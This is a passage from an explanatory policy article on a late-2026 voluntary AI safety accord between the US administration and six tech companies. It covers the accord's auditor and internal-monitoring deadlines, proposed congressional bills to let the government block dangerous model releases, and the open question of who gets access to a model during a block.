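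On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. A task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission oversees the administration's work on AI, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

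The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and none of the four goals concerns which defenders get a model first. The auditors could still help with one of the problems from April, when outsiders had to trust Anthropic's account of its own model. They could check whether a model is as dangerous as its developer says and whether its safeguards are too weak for general release. That would help rejected defenders only if the auditors published their findings or a regulator acted on them.

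Congress is considering stronger measures, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The others are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

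Anthropic supports a power of this kind. In its June statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The signatories of Stamos's letter disagree among themselves about regulation, but they ask that any rules be based on scientific tests, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and go no further than safety requires. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model only temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

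A law like that could prevent another unexplained letter on a Friday afternoon. It would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. A power to block a release also doesn't settle who should have the model during the block, so the X-ray company would still need a rule on how to apply for access.
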